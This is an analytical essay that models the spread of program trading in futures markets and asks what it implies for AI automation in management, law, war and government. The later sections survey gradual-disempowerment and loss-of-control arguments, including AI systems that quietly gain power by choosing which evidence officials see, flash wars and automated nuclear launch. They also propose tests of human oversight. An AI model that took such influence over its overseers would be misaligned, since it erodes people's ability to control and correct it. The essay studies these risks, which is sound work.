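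A constant rate also implies implausibly high shares for earlier years. If the logarithm had always risen by 0.06 a year in currencies, programs would have had about 54% of trading in 1992, when CME's Globex system was new and ran only after hours. Daytime Globex trading in currencies, alongside the pits, began in 2001, according to the CFTC. If programs had 10% of trading at the end of that year, which is probably an overestimate, the logarithm rose by an average of 0.27 a year up to late 2015, more than four times the later rate.

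Growth was faster still on the currency platform EBS, where programs reached about 35% of trade sides by the end of 2007. Their share at the end of 2003 is a guess. If it was 1%, the slope was about 1.0 a year, and if it was 5%, the slope was about 0.6. Much of this growth came from hedge funds that had never traded on EBS by hand. The replicator equation can't explain how automation begins, because a share of zero stays at zero, so a modeller has to supply the date when the platform admitted programs.

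The CFTC's figures for 2012–14 give an earlier slope for each futures group, but two of them were probably swapped. As printed, programs had 62% of share-index volume and 67% of interest-rate volume, which would mean that by 2014–16 automation had risen by 15% in relative terms in share-index futures and fallen slightly in interest-rate futures. Markets Media reported rises of 7.5% and 6.9%. Swapping the two CFTC figures gives rises of 6.9% and 7.7%, which are much closer. The Markets Media article isn't a reliable check on its own, because its growth figures for farm products don't fit the CFTC's data, but a swap is still the most likely explanation. If the figures were swapped, interest-rate automation did not pause before 2016.

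With that correction, the slope in interest rates was 0.10 in both intervals, as the simple model predicts. The slope fell from 0.11 to 0.05 in share indexes, from 0.09 to 0.06 in currencies, from at most 0.21 to 0.14 in farm products, and from 0.21 to 0.19 in energy. It rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in metals.

### A ceiling or a slower kind of trade?

One way to make growth slow down is to add a ceiling, *K*:

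d*s*/d*t* = *r s*(1 − *s*/*K*).

The share then levels off at *K* instead of 100%. Alternatively, a model can divide trading into easy and hard kinds, each with its own growth rate. Programs take over the easy trades first, so total growth slows, but the share may still reach 100% eventually.

Two figures per market can't distinguish between these models. Each row below reproduces the 82.7% and 84.4% for currencies exactly.

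| Assumption about currency futures | Growth rate | Prediction for November 2024–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 86% | 0.37 | 86% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 0.14 | 88% |
| No ceiling | 0.06 | 90% |
| No ceiling, but 80% of trading is easy and fully automated, and 20% is hard | 0.30 in the hard part | 95% |

The estimated growth rate varies sixfold depending on the assumed ceiling, which can't be checked against the data. A new CFTC figure for 2024–26 would help a good deal, because a share of 95% would rule out the low ceilings.

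The 2012–14 figures can be used to calculate a ceiling, but the result is unreliable. Taking "almost 80 percent" as 80%, the three currency shares imply a ceiling of 87%. If the first share were 80.9% instead, they would imply no ceiling below 100%. Uncertainty about how the CFTC counted the first period could easily account for that 0.9-point difference.

The answer also depends on the equation. Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, propose a simple model of work in general. Each year machines take over a fraction α of the tasks that people still do, while new human work appears equal to a fraction β of the tasks that machines do. If *x* is the machines' share,

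d*x*/d*t* = α(1 − *x*) − β*x*,

and it settles at α/(α + β). With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, it settles at two thirds. Unlike the S-curve, this path is steepest at the start. The table fits both curves to the three futures shares for each group.

| Futures group | Ceiling from the S-curve | Ceiling from Alpay and colleagues' equation |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 87% | 87% |
| Share indexes | 75% | 75% |
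| Farm products | 63% | 70% |
| Energy | 88% | None below 100% |
| Interest rates | 96% | None below 100% |
| Metals | No sensible fit | No sensible fit |

The low ceiling for farm products is hard to believe because programs' share of wheat futures had already reached 62.2%, after rising nine points in two years. Growth in metals was speeding up, so no curve that levels off can fit all three figures.

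Data on separate kinds of trade are more useful than another curve. In the electronic market for E-mini S&P 500 futures, the slope was about 0.09 for outright trades and 0.21 for spreads. The combined slope was lower than either, at 0.07, because spread trading, which people still did mostly by hand, grew from 6.4% to 8.0% of volume. A modeller who saw only the total would underestimate how fast programs were taking over both kinds of trade.

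### What recent models could use

Alpay and colleagues chose their values of α and β as illustrations and say they did not derive them from data. The same applies to their replicator model, in which the share of each kind of task done by AI changes every year by

*r x*(1 − *x*)(AI's payoff − people's payoff).

In the model, *r* is 0.2. In routine work, AI's payoff starts at 1.0 and rises by 0.05 a year, while people's stays at 0.8. AI's share of this work grows from 30% in 2025 to 87% in 2045. In complex work, AI's payoff starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.02 a year. It stays below people's 1.2 throughout this period, so AI's share falls from 5% to under 1%. Routine work makes up 60% of the total, so AI does 53% of all tasks in 2045.

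In that model the slope for routine work rises from 0.04 a year to about 0.24, which is close to the range for the futures groups, but in most of those groups the slope was falling or flat. Trading shares also determine only the product of *r* and the payoff gap. Traders who respond weakly to a large gap produce the same curve as traders who respond strongly to a small one, so telling them apart requires data on profits. The model has a ceiling because it assumes that people stay better at complex work. Testing that assumption with trading data would require following particular kinds of trade for many years.

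*The AI Layoff Trap* has a more specific prediction about competition. In its model, a firm saves *d* on each task it automates but pays integration costs that rise with every further task, at a rate *k*. Each displaced worker then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales. With *N* equal firms, the firm that automated bears only ℓ/*N* of this loss. It therefore automates (*d* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, although (*d* − ℓ)/*k* would give the firms the highest joint profit. The excess is

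ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*,

which grows with the number of firms. The paper's illustrative values, with the wage set at 1, give *d* = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.35. If *k* is also 1, two firms each automate 52.5% of their tasks and ten firms 66.5%, while 35% would be best for them jointly.

Trading records could help estimate *N*, and perhaps *d* and *k* if firms disclosed their accounts. They are of little use for estimating ℓ, because few of the clerks who lost their jobs were customers for interest-rate futures. Locals traded with their own money, so ℓ wasn't quite zero, but it must have been small. Without lost sales, the model predicts no excess automation, however many firms compete.

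The futures data allow only a crude comparison, and it doesn't support a link between automation and the number of competitors either. Of the 14 contracts with counts of large accounts, corn, soybean and live cattle futures had the lowest automated shares in 2016–18, though each had more than 700 large accounts. Yen futures had the highest share, 88.6%, with 372 large accounts. This isn't a fair test of the model, because accounts aren't firms and automation may itself have reduced the number of large accounts.

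Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, puts a price on falling behind. In this model of people who let AI do their reasoning, somebody who produces *y* when the average is *ȳ* receives

*y* − χ max(0, *ȳ* − *y*).

The parameter χ measures competitive pressure. If the average is 100, a person who produces 80 receives 80 when χ is zero and 70 when it is 0.5, a penalty of 10. As others use more AI, the average rises, so a person who changes nothing starts to incur a penalty. Meng calls the resulting harm an arms-race externality.

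χ, the penalty for falling behind, is the parameter in these models closest to the competitive delegation thesis. The nearest evidence in trading comes from Baron and colleagues, who found that firms trading Swedish shares went on to earn more after moving up the speed ranking. Turning that finding into a value of χ would be difficult. Everybody keeps up in Meng's equilibrium, so nobody incurs the penalty, and its size can be estimated only from data on firms that fell behind. The model's penalty also grows steadily with the shortfall, whereas a trader who loses a race by a microsecond gets no more than one who loses by a second.

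Meng's model also has a learning rate for risk, which is the fixed fraction by which people reduce their estimate of the chance of a failure after each period without one. If the fraction is 10% a year, somebody who starts with an estimate of 10% will put the risk at 3.5% after ten years without a failure. Regulators could estimate a similar rate if they collected records of when trading firms loosened their position limits.

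Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list replicator models calibrated with experiments and field data among the designs for future research on behaviour such as cooperation and trust between people and AI. For decisions to delegate, they suggest simulations and experiments. Trading records could add years of real decisions with money at stake, which experiments lack.

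### Separating competition from cost saving

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm wants to automate the same amount whatever its rivals do. In Meng's model, and in the one by Biais and colleagues on fast trading, a rival's choice can make automation more attractive. A small change to the replicator equation allows for both:

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(*c* + *ps*).

Here *c* is an advantage that programs have whether or not rivals have automated, such as a lower wage bill, and *p* is the extra pressure from rivals that have already automated. The slope is now *c* + *ps*, so if *p* is positive, the slope should rise as automation spreads.

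It mostly didn't in futures between 2012 and 2018. This is only modest evidence against strong and growing pressure at these levels of automation, because traders probably automated the easiest trades first. If *c* was falling for that reason, the fall could have hidden a positive *p*. The strongest pressure may also have come earlier, when floor traders and people at screens first competed with programs.

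The equation gives an implausible result for metals, which at first look like an example of growing pressure. The fitted *c* is negative, so programs would have lost ground whenever their share was below about 40% and could never have reached 47%. Haynes and Roberts found that gold and silver moved sharply towards trades between two programs near the start of the 2016–18 period. A change at a few large accounts would explain that better than gradually spreading pressure would.

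Splitting the total wrongly between *c* and *p* can greatly change a model's predictions, even when the total is right. The farm-product slope of 0.14 is equally consistent with *c* = 0.14 and *p* = 0, or with *c* = 0.04 and *p* = 0.2, since the average share was about 52%. If a government removed the competitive pressure, automation would continue at 0.14 under the first pair of values but slow to 0.04 under the second.

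The slope also reflects both manual traders switching to programs and already automated accounts taking more of the business. Haynes and Roberts's figures by account size give a rough idea of the balance. In crude oil, about half of the rise in the automated share of electronic trading came from large accounts, which were already more automated, doing a larger share of the trading. That shift accounted for about a quarter of the rise in gold and only 7% in corn. The rest came from more automation within each size group, but that too could include automated accounts outgrowing manual ones of similar size.

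So "shares follow payoffs" describes crude oil and corn about equally well, although different things seem to have happened in them.

### Measurement errors and a shared history

Small differences in measurement can greatly change a growth rate. One of Haynes and Roberts's tables gives programs 65.0% of gold volume in 2014–16, but two others imply about 53.1%. The first table gives almost exactly 53.1% for copper, so a row is probably misplaced. The slope for gold is 0.06 with a share of 65.0% and 0.31 with a share of 53.1%.

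Changing the definition of automated trading can have the same effect. Programs accounted for 55% of grain and oilseed volume in 2016–18, but at least 70% by the count in the CFTC's other study, which Gizmodo reported. At the slope for those crops, going from 55% to 70% would take about five years, so a modeller who joined the two sources into one series would find five years of growth that never happened. The same exchange, CME Group, may have useful older data, because it already required automated systems to be declared in 2010, before it began labelling every order. Using those data might carry a similar risk, since a count of declared systems needn't match a count of labelled orders.

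The six futures groups also provide less evidence than six separate experiments would. They trade on the same exchange, often through the same firms, and all of them benefited when computers and networks got cheaper. A standard formula for the effective number of independent cases is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between them. Six groups with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.8 only 1.2. Nobody can measure the correlation properly from two slopes per group, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Adding EBS and European shares helps less than it seems to, since many of the same banks and trading firms were active there too.

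Researchers also study trading partly because automation succeeded there. To see how much this could matter, suppose the true growth rates for many kinds of decision are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1. If researchers write about only the fastest-growing half, the average in the literature is 0.2, even if they measure every case perfectly.

CME's smaller markets show what such a selection leaves out. Programs did essentially none of the trading in coal and electricity futures in either period, because almost all of it took place off the electronic platform. In biofuels their share fell from 2.4% to 1.2%, a slope of −0.35. In futures on interest-rate swaps it rose only from 47.5% to 48.0%. These markets are so small that they hardly affect the group totals, but a model meant for many kinds of institution should probably give them more weight than their volume suggests,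 because they show conditions in which automation stalled or never began.

### Ranges for a modeller

The table gives the values that seem most defensible. The confidence column refers to how well the range describes trading.

| Quantity | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate where programs already have about half the market or more | 0.05–0.29 a year | Fairly high for the main US futures groups in 2014–18, low for other periods |
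| Growth rate soon after programs gain access | 0.6–1.0 a year | Low, because it rests on EBS alone and a guessed starting share |
| Ceiling | Somewhere between 84% and 100% for US currency futures, unknown elsewhere | High for the lower limit, very low for any exact value |
| Part of the growth rate due to competition | Anywhere from none to all of it | Very low |
| Regulatory lag after a visible problem | Five weeks to about 11 years, or no rule at all | High for the individual dates, low for a typical value |
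| Concentration, as the share of volume from large accounts | 44–76% in the main US futures contracts | Medium, because one firm can have several accounts |

Averaging regulatory lag over only the rules that took effect would make regulators look faster than they were, because it leaves out the rules that never did. Electronic trading overtook the pits at CME in 2004. The CFTC required brokers to screen orders automatically in 2012, a lag of eight years. It withdrew its proposed Regulation AT in 2020, so the lag for that rule is at least 16 years. Statisticians call the second lag "censored" because they know only its minimum.

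The change in concentration is clearer. Between 2014–16 and 2016–18, large accounts' share of volume rose in 13 of the 14 contracts, and the number of large accounts fell in 12. In gold, their share rose from 48.5% to 59.9%. This fits a model in which automation favours big traders, although two periods are too few to project the trend.

A modeller should run the full range of each parameter and see which conclusions hold throughout, rather than report a single forecast from the middle values. With no ceiling, going from 10% to 80% takes about 72 years at a growth rate of 0.05, 12 years at 0.29, and less than four at 1.0. The CFTC could narrow the range considerably, because it can link the automated label on each order to the account that sent it and look for the losses before switching that would distinguish *p* from *c*.

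## How far does the lesson of trading carry to other decisions?

Machines would probably take over decisions in management, law and government more slowly than they did in trading, where firms could find out unusually quickly whether a program worked. Language models weaken that conclusion, because one model can do many kinds of work, while trading firms had to build a program for each task. The conclusion also applies poorly to war, because armies have stronger reasons to hurry than most businesses do.

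Writers who use trading as a warning argue, roughly, that competition left traders little choice but to hand decisions to programs, and that people then lost control of the market. They expect the same to happen to companies, armies and governments, because these also compete. The record best supports the first step of this argument. Programs did take over most decisions about individual orders, and competition clearly pushed market makers to use them, though cost savings may explain much of the rest of the shift. It is less clear that people lost control, or that other sectors resemble trading closely enough for the lesson to apply.

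### Trading in writing about AI

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of small disruptions that weakens a system until one event causes a catastrophe. Chin uses the 2010 flash crash to show that such a catastrophe doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do. Firms took years to automate, and the market then collapsed within minutes. Chin concedes that nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash. It is decent evidence that slow adoption can end in sudden failure, but we can learn little from it about the rest of Chin's scenario, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic needs.

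Eisenpress (2024) argues in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* that companies will have to adopt AI managers or lose to those that do, and that political parties will face the same pressure at elections. Eisenpress also says the algorithms of 2010 moved too fast for human oversight. That is true of the worst minutes of the crash, but a person had decided to make the large sale that preceded them, and a five-second halt was enough to steady the futures.

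Trading is a good test of the account of eroding control in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though the paper doesn't use it as an example. In that account, AI first handles routine tasks, then whole operations. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the machines off becomes too disruptive. Trading matches this for the market as a whole, because investors would lose most of the offers they trade against if every program stopped at once. But a single firm can switch off its own program and lose little beyond its own income.

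In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the example of algorithmic trading to AI assistants that bargain for their users. Two assistants might compete for the same hotel room, and one might accept payment to give way. More capable assistants tend to get better deals, so each user has a reason to upgrade when others do. Tomašev and colleagues predict "high-frequency negotiation", which could become as important as high-frequency trading is now. They suggest partly separating such markets from the human economy, perhaps with a special currency, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. This would need broad agreement, because no single company or government controls how separate they are.

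### Why trading was easy to automate

A market maker can tell within seconds whether its program made money on a trade. Even if the program is right only 51% of the time, its expected gain reaches twice the standard deviation after about 10,000 equal-sized trades.

If it takes 10,000 decisions to show that a program has a small edge, a firm that makes 25,000 trades a day can collect them in less than half a day, while a company that buys two businesses a year would need 5,000 years. Even if the program chose acquisitions correctly 60% of the time, equally strong evidence would take 100 acquisitions, or 50 years. Managers therefore have much less evidence that handing such decisions to a program is profitable, although they may do it anyway to copy their rivals. Lawyers and officials also wait a long time for results, and they can't rerun a trial or a policy to see how else it might have gone.

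Trading also deals in standard products. All E-mini futures with the same expiry date are identical, and a program can read their price as a number. A lawsuit involves documents, conversations and half-remembered promises, which kept older software out of most legal work. Language models can read the documents, so this obstacle is shrinking. A company can also copy a trained model for the cost of the computing, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, while a human expert takes years to train. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

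If Mowshowitz is right, trading's rates are not an upper limit. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), however, expect in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. The history of Chicago's exchanges supports this view, since CME had an electronic system in 1992, yet the pits still had about 30% of Chicago's volume in 2005.

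A central venue probably sped up automation as well. EBS could admit programs to its whole market at once, and an exchange's power to halt all trading made program failures less frightening. A court system has some of this power, since it can decide which filings to accept from every lawyer. But companies deal with one another through many separate contracts, which nobody can pause all at once.

Trading is most misleading as a guide to possible damage when it is applied to armies, which have no regulator over them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a "flash war", in which automated defences respond to one another's attacks before people can step in. Unlike the fall in share prices in 2010, which quickly reversed, deaths from a mistaken counter-attack would be irreversible.

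Trading employed few people and paid them well. Snashall and Cliff note that big banks once competed to hire the best traders and now also compete for the best designers of trading programs. Because traders were highly paid, replacing each one saved more money, and a few thousand floor workers had little political weight. By contrast, the United States alone has more than a million lawyers, and they largely write the rules on who may practise law.

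The owners of a trading firm have a simple goal, profit, and can check progress every evening, while governments spend much of their time arguing about what their goals should be. The rates measured in trading show how fast people let machines decide how to pursue a settled goal, so we can't use them to put an upper or lower limit on how fast people might let machines choose the goals.

The table shows how each difference should affect the speed of automation, compared with trading.

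| Difference from trading | Management | Law | War | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results take longer to measure | Slower | Slower | Slower for strategy, similar for missile defence | Slower |
| Cases vary more | Slower | Slower, except for routine documents | Slower | Slower, except for routine claims |
| No central venue can admit or halt everyone | Slower | Similar, where courts play this role | Unclear, and failures are harder to stop | Similar within one government |
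| More people can resist | Slower | Slower | Unclear, since machines can spare soldiers' lives | Slower |
| Goals are harder to state | Somewhat slower | Slower | Slower for strategy | Slower |

In war, the threat from rivals could outweigh all of this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will replace human operators because machines are faster and may be cheaper. For weapons that must react within seconds, the rates of automation seen in trading could well be a lower limit. Leaders have less reason to hand over decisions such as whether to start a war, but they might eventually do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and suggests that weaker states that are falling behind might want something similar.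 It also acknowledges that AI could make some of these decisions more rationally than people do.

### Did people keep control?

There is a strong case that people kept control of the larger decisions in trading. Programs made thousands of small decisions for a pension fund, but its committee still chose what to own. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are good at building narrow tools for the few tasks that need superhuman speed while keeping control of the whole. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to having a person approve every action, because that person would either start approving everything without scrutiny or lose to a faster competitor.

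Trading firms came to rely on much the same methods. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes their position limits and layers of rules, which changed faster after major disruptions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms that control their AI poorly to lose out in the market, as Knight Capital did when it lost its independence within a year of its software failure. On this view, automation took over a tedious job and left people the decisions they cared about. Many small investors also got cheaper trades.

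The same history also supports a darker view. A market maker that refused to automate faced losses to faster rivals, whatever its owners preferred. Software then took over much of the oversight too, because people couldn't react in time. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (2021) says trading programs change so often that checking every change is a heavy burden, and suggests that algorithms could partly replace the human approvers. When prices collapsed in 2010, no single trading firm could stop the fall, but CME's system stopped it automatically.

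People may also have lost things that profits don't measure. A report for a British government review, *Impersonal efficiency and dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, argues that distrust of floor brokers and specialists pushed markets towards anonymity, and that informal norms and human judgment were lost as a result. Cartlidge, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, observes that designers of complex systems still expect people to diagnose and fix failures. That gets harder as people do less of the routine work.

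Even the owners' control of the goal may be limited, because the goal has to be profitable. That rules out supporting the market through a crash at a loss. Some investors are now delegating more than the means of reaching their goal. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. An agent that picks the shares is making the kind of decision that the pension committee kept for itself.

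These views differ more over what counts as control than over what happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers on AI use the term in many different ways. Investors kept control in the sense that they could still choose what to own and withdraw their money, but market makers largely lost it in the sense of being able to stay in business while doing the work by hand. Pension funds could still trade by hand at some cost, and slower firms survived in London, so the claim that nobody could refuse is too strong.

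The reassuring view is right about most of trading, but it relies on exchanges and regulators that could halt trading for everyone. It also relies on owners being able to check the results without trusting the program, as a fund can by looking at what it holds and what it paid. Governments often lack such a check. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Tang emperors in China used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems seemed urgent, though the emperor still made the final decision. Niu thinks AI systems that select evidence and draft recommendations could gain similar power while officials keep signing the documents.

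Niu also finds that countries with more capable, more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. These governments may have had fewer failures, or they may be hiding them by dealing with them internally. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will treat human deliberation as a slow, expensive step and remove it. Farrell and Shalizi disagree in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), arguing that a bureaucracy without people would be impossible even with AI that had human-level general intelligence.

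### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up this loss but, Jedlička argues, leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries' paths to diverge because their institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed, and accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

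Nobody seems to have published a reply to the objection yet, but Kulveit and colleagues had already partly answered it in 2025. They considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and argued that the pressures in different parts of society reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing governments and public opinion. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs.

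Trading gives each side some support. Floor members delayed electronic trading in London and Chicago but couldn't prevent it, and the industry's objections helped defeat Regulation AT. Both outcomes are close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. But programs' share of trading stayed unusually low in China, which fits Jedlička's expectation that countries will diverge.

Trading is a weak test of mass resistance, though. Few people outside the industry cared who filled an order. Many floor traders also owned part of their exchange and could gain when it automated, while most office workers have no comparable stake in their employer.

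### Evidence to look for in other sectors

Lawsuits could show whether competition forces people to automate. If one side uses AI to send 50 document requests instead of five, the other side's lawyers have to answer them, however loyal their client is. The pressure would closely resemble that on market makers if firms that still work by hand see their costs per case rise as their opponents adopt AI, and then adopt it themselves. If these firms lose only clients who want lower fees, they are more like brokers who kept trading by hand after rivals bought execution algorithms.

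Companies could test their oversight by planting known mistakes among an AI system's recommendations. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 in the first year and 30 three years later, oversight has weakened, even if a manager still signs every decision. If the number holds steady while the company stays competitive, the pessimistic lesson from trading, that competition erodes human oversight, doesn't carry over. Companies could also switch a system off for one day each year and record the cost. If that cost rose steeply over the years, it would fit the entanglement that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts.

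For governments, Niu suggests checking whether officials can still trace the evidence behind a recommendation, how many options they see, and whether people can effectively challenge the result. Counting how often officials accept a machine's advice is less useful, because the advice they accept may be good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, makes the similar point that deferring to AI doesn't necessarily harm individuals. The more worrying sign would be if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone but produced results that reflected human values less well.

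In war, the most informative evidence would be an agreement that held through a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. If rivals complied under threat, it would show that competition is not enough to force countries to hand decisions to machines, even where the pressure is strongest. Compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily see whether a person or a program will decide to fire them.
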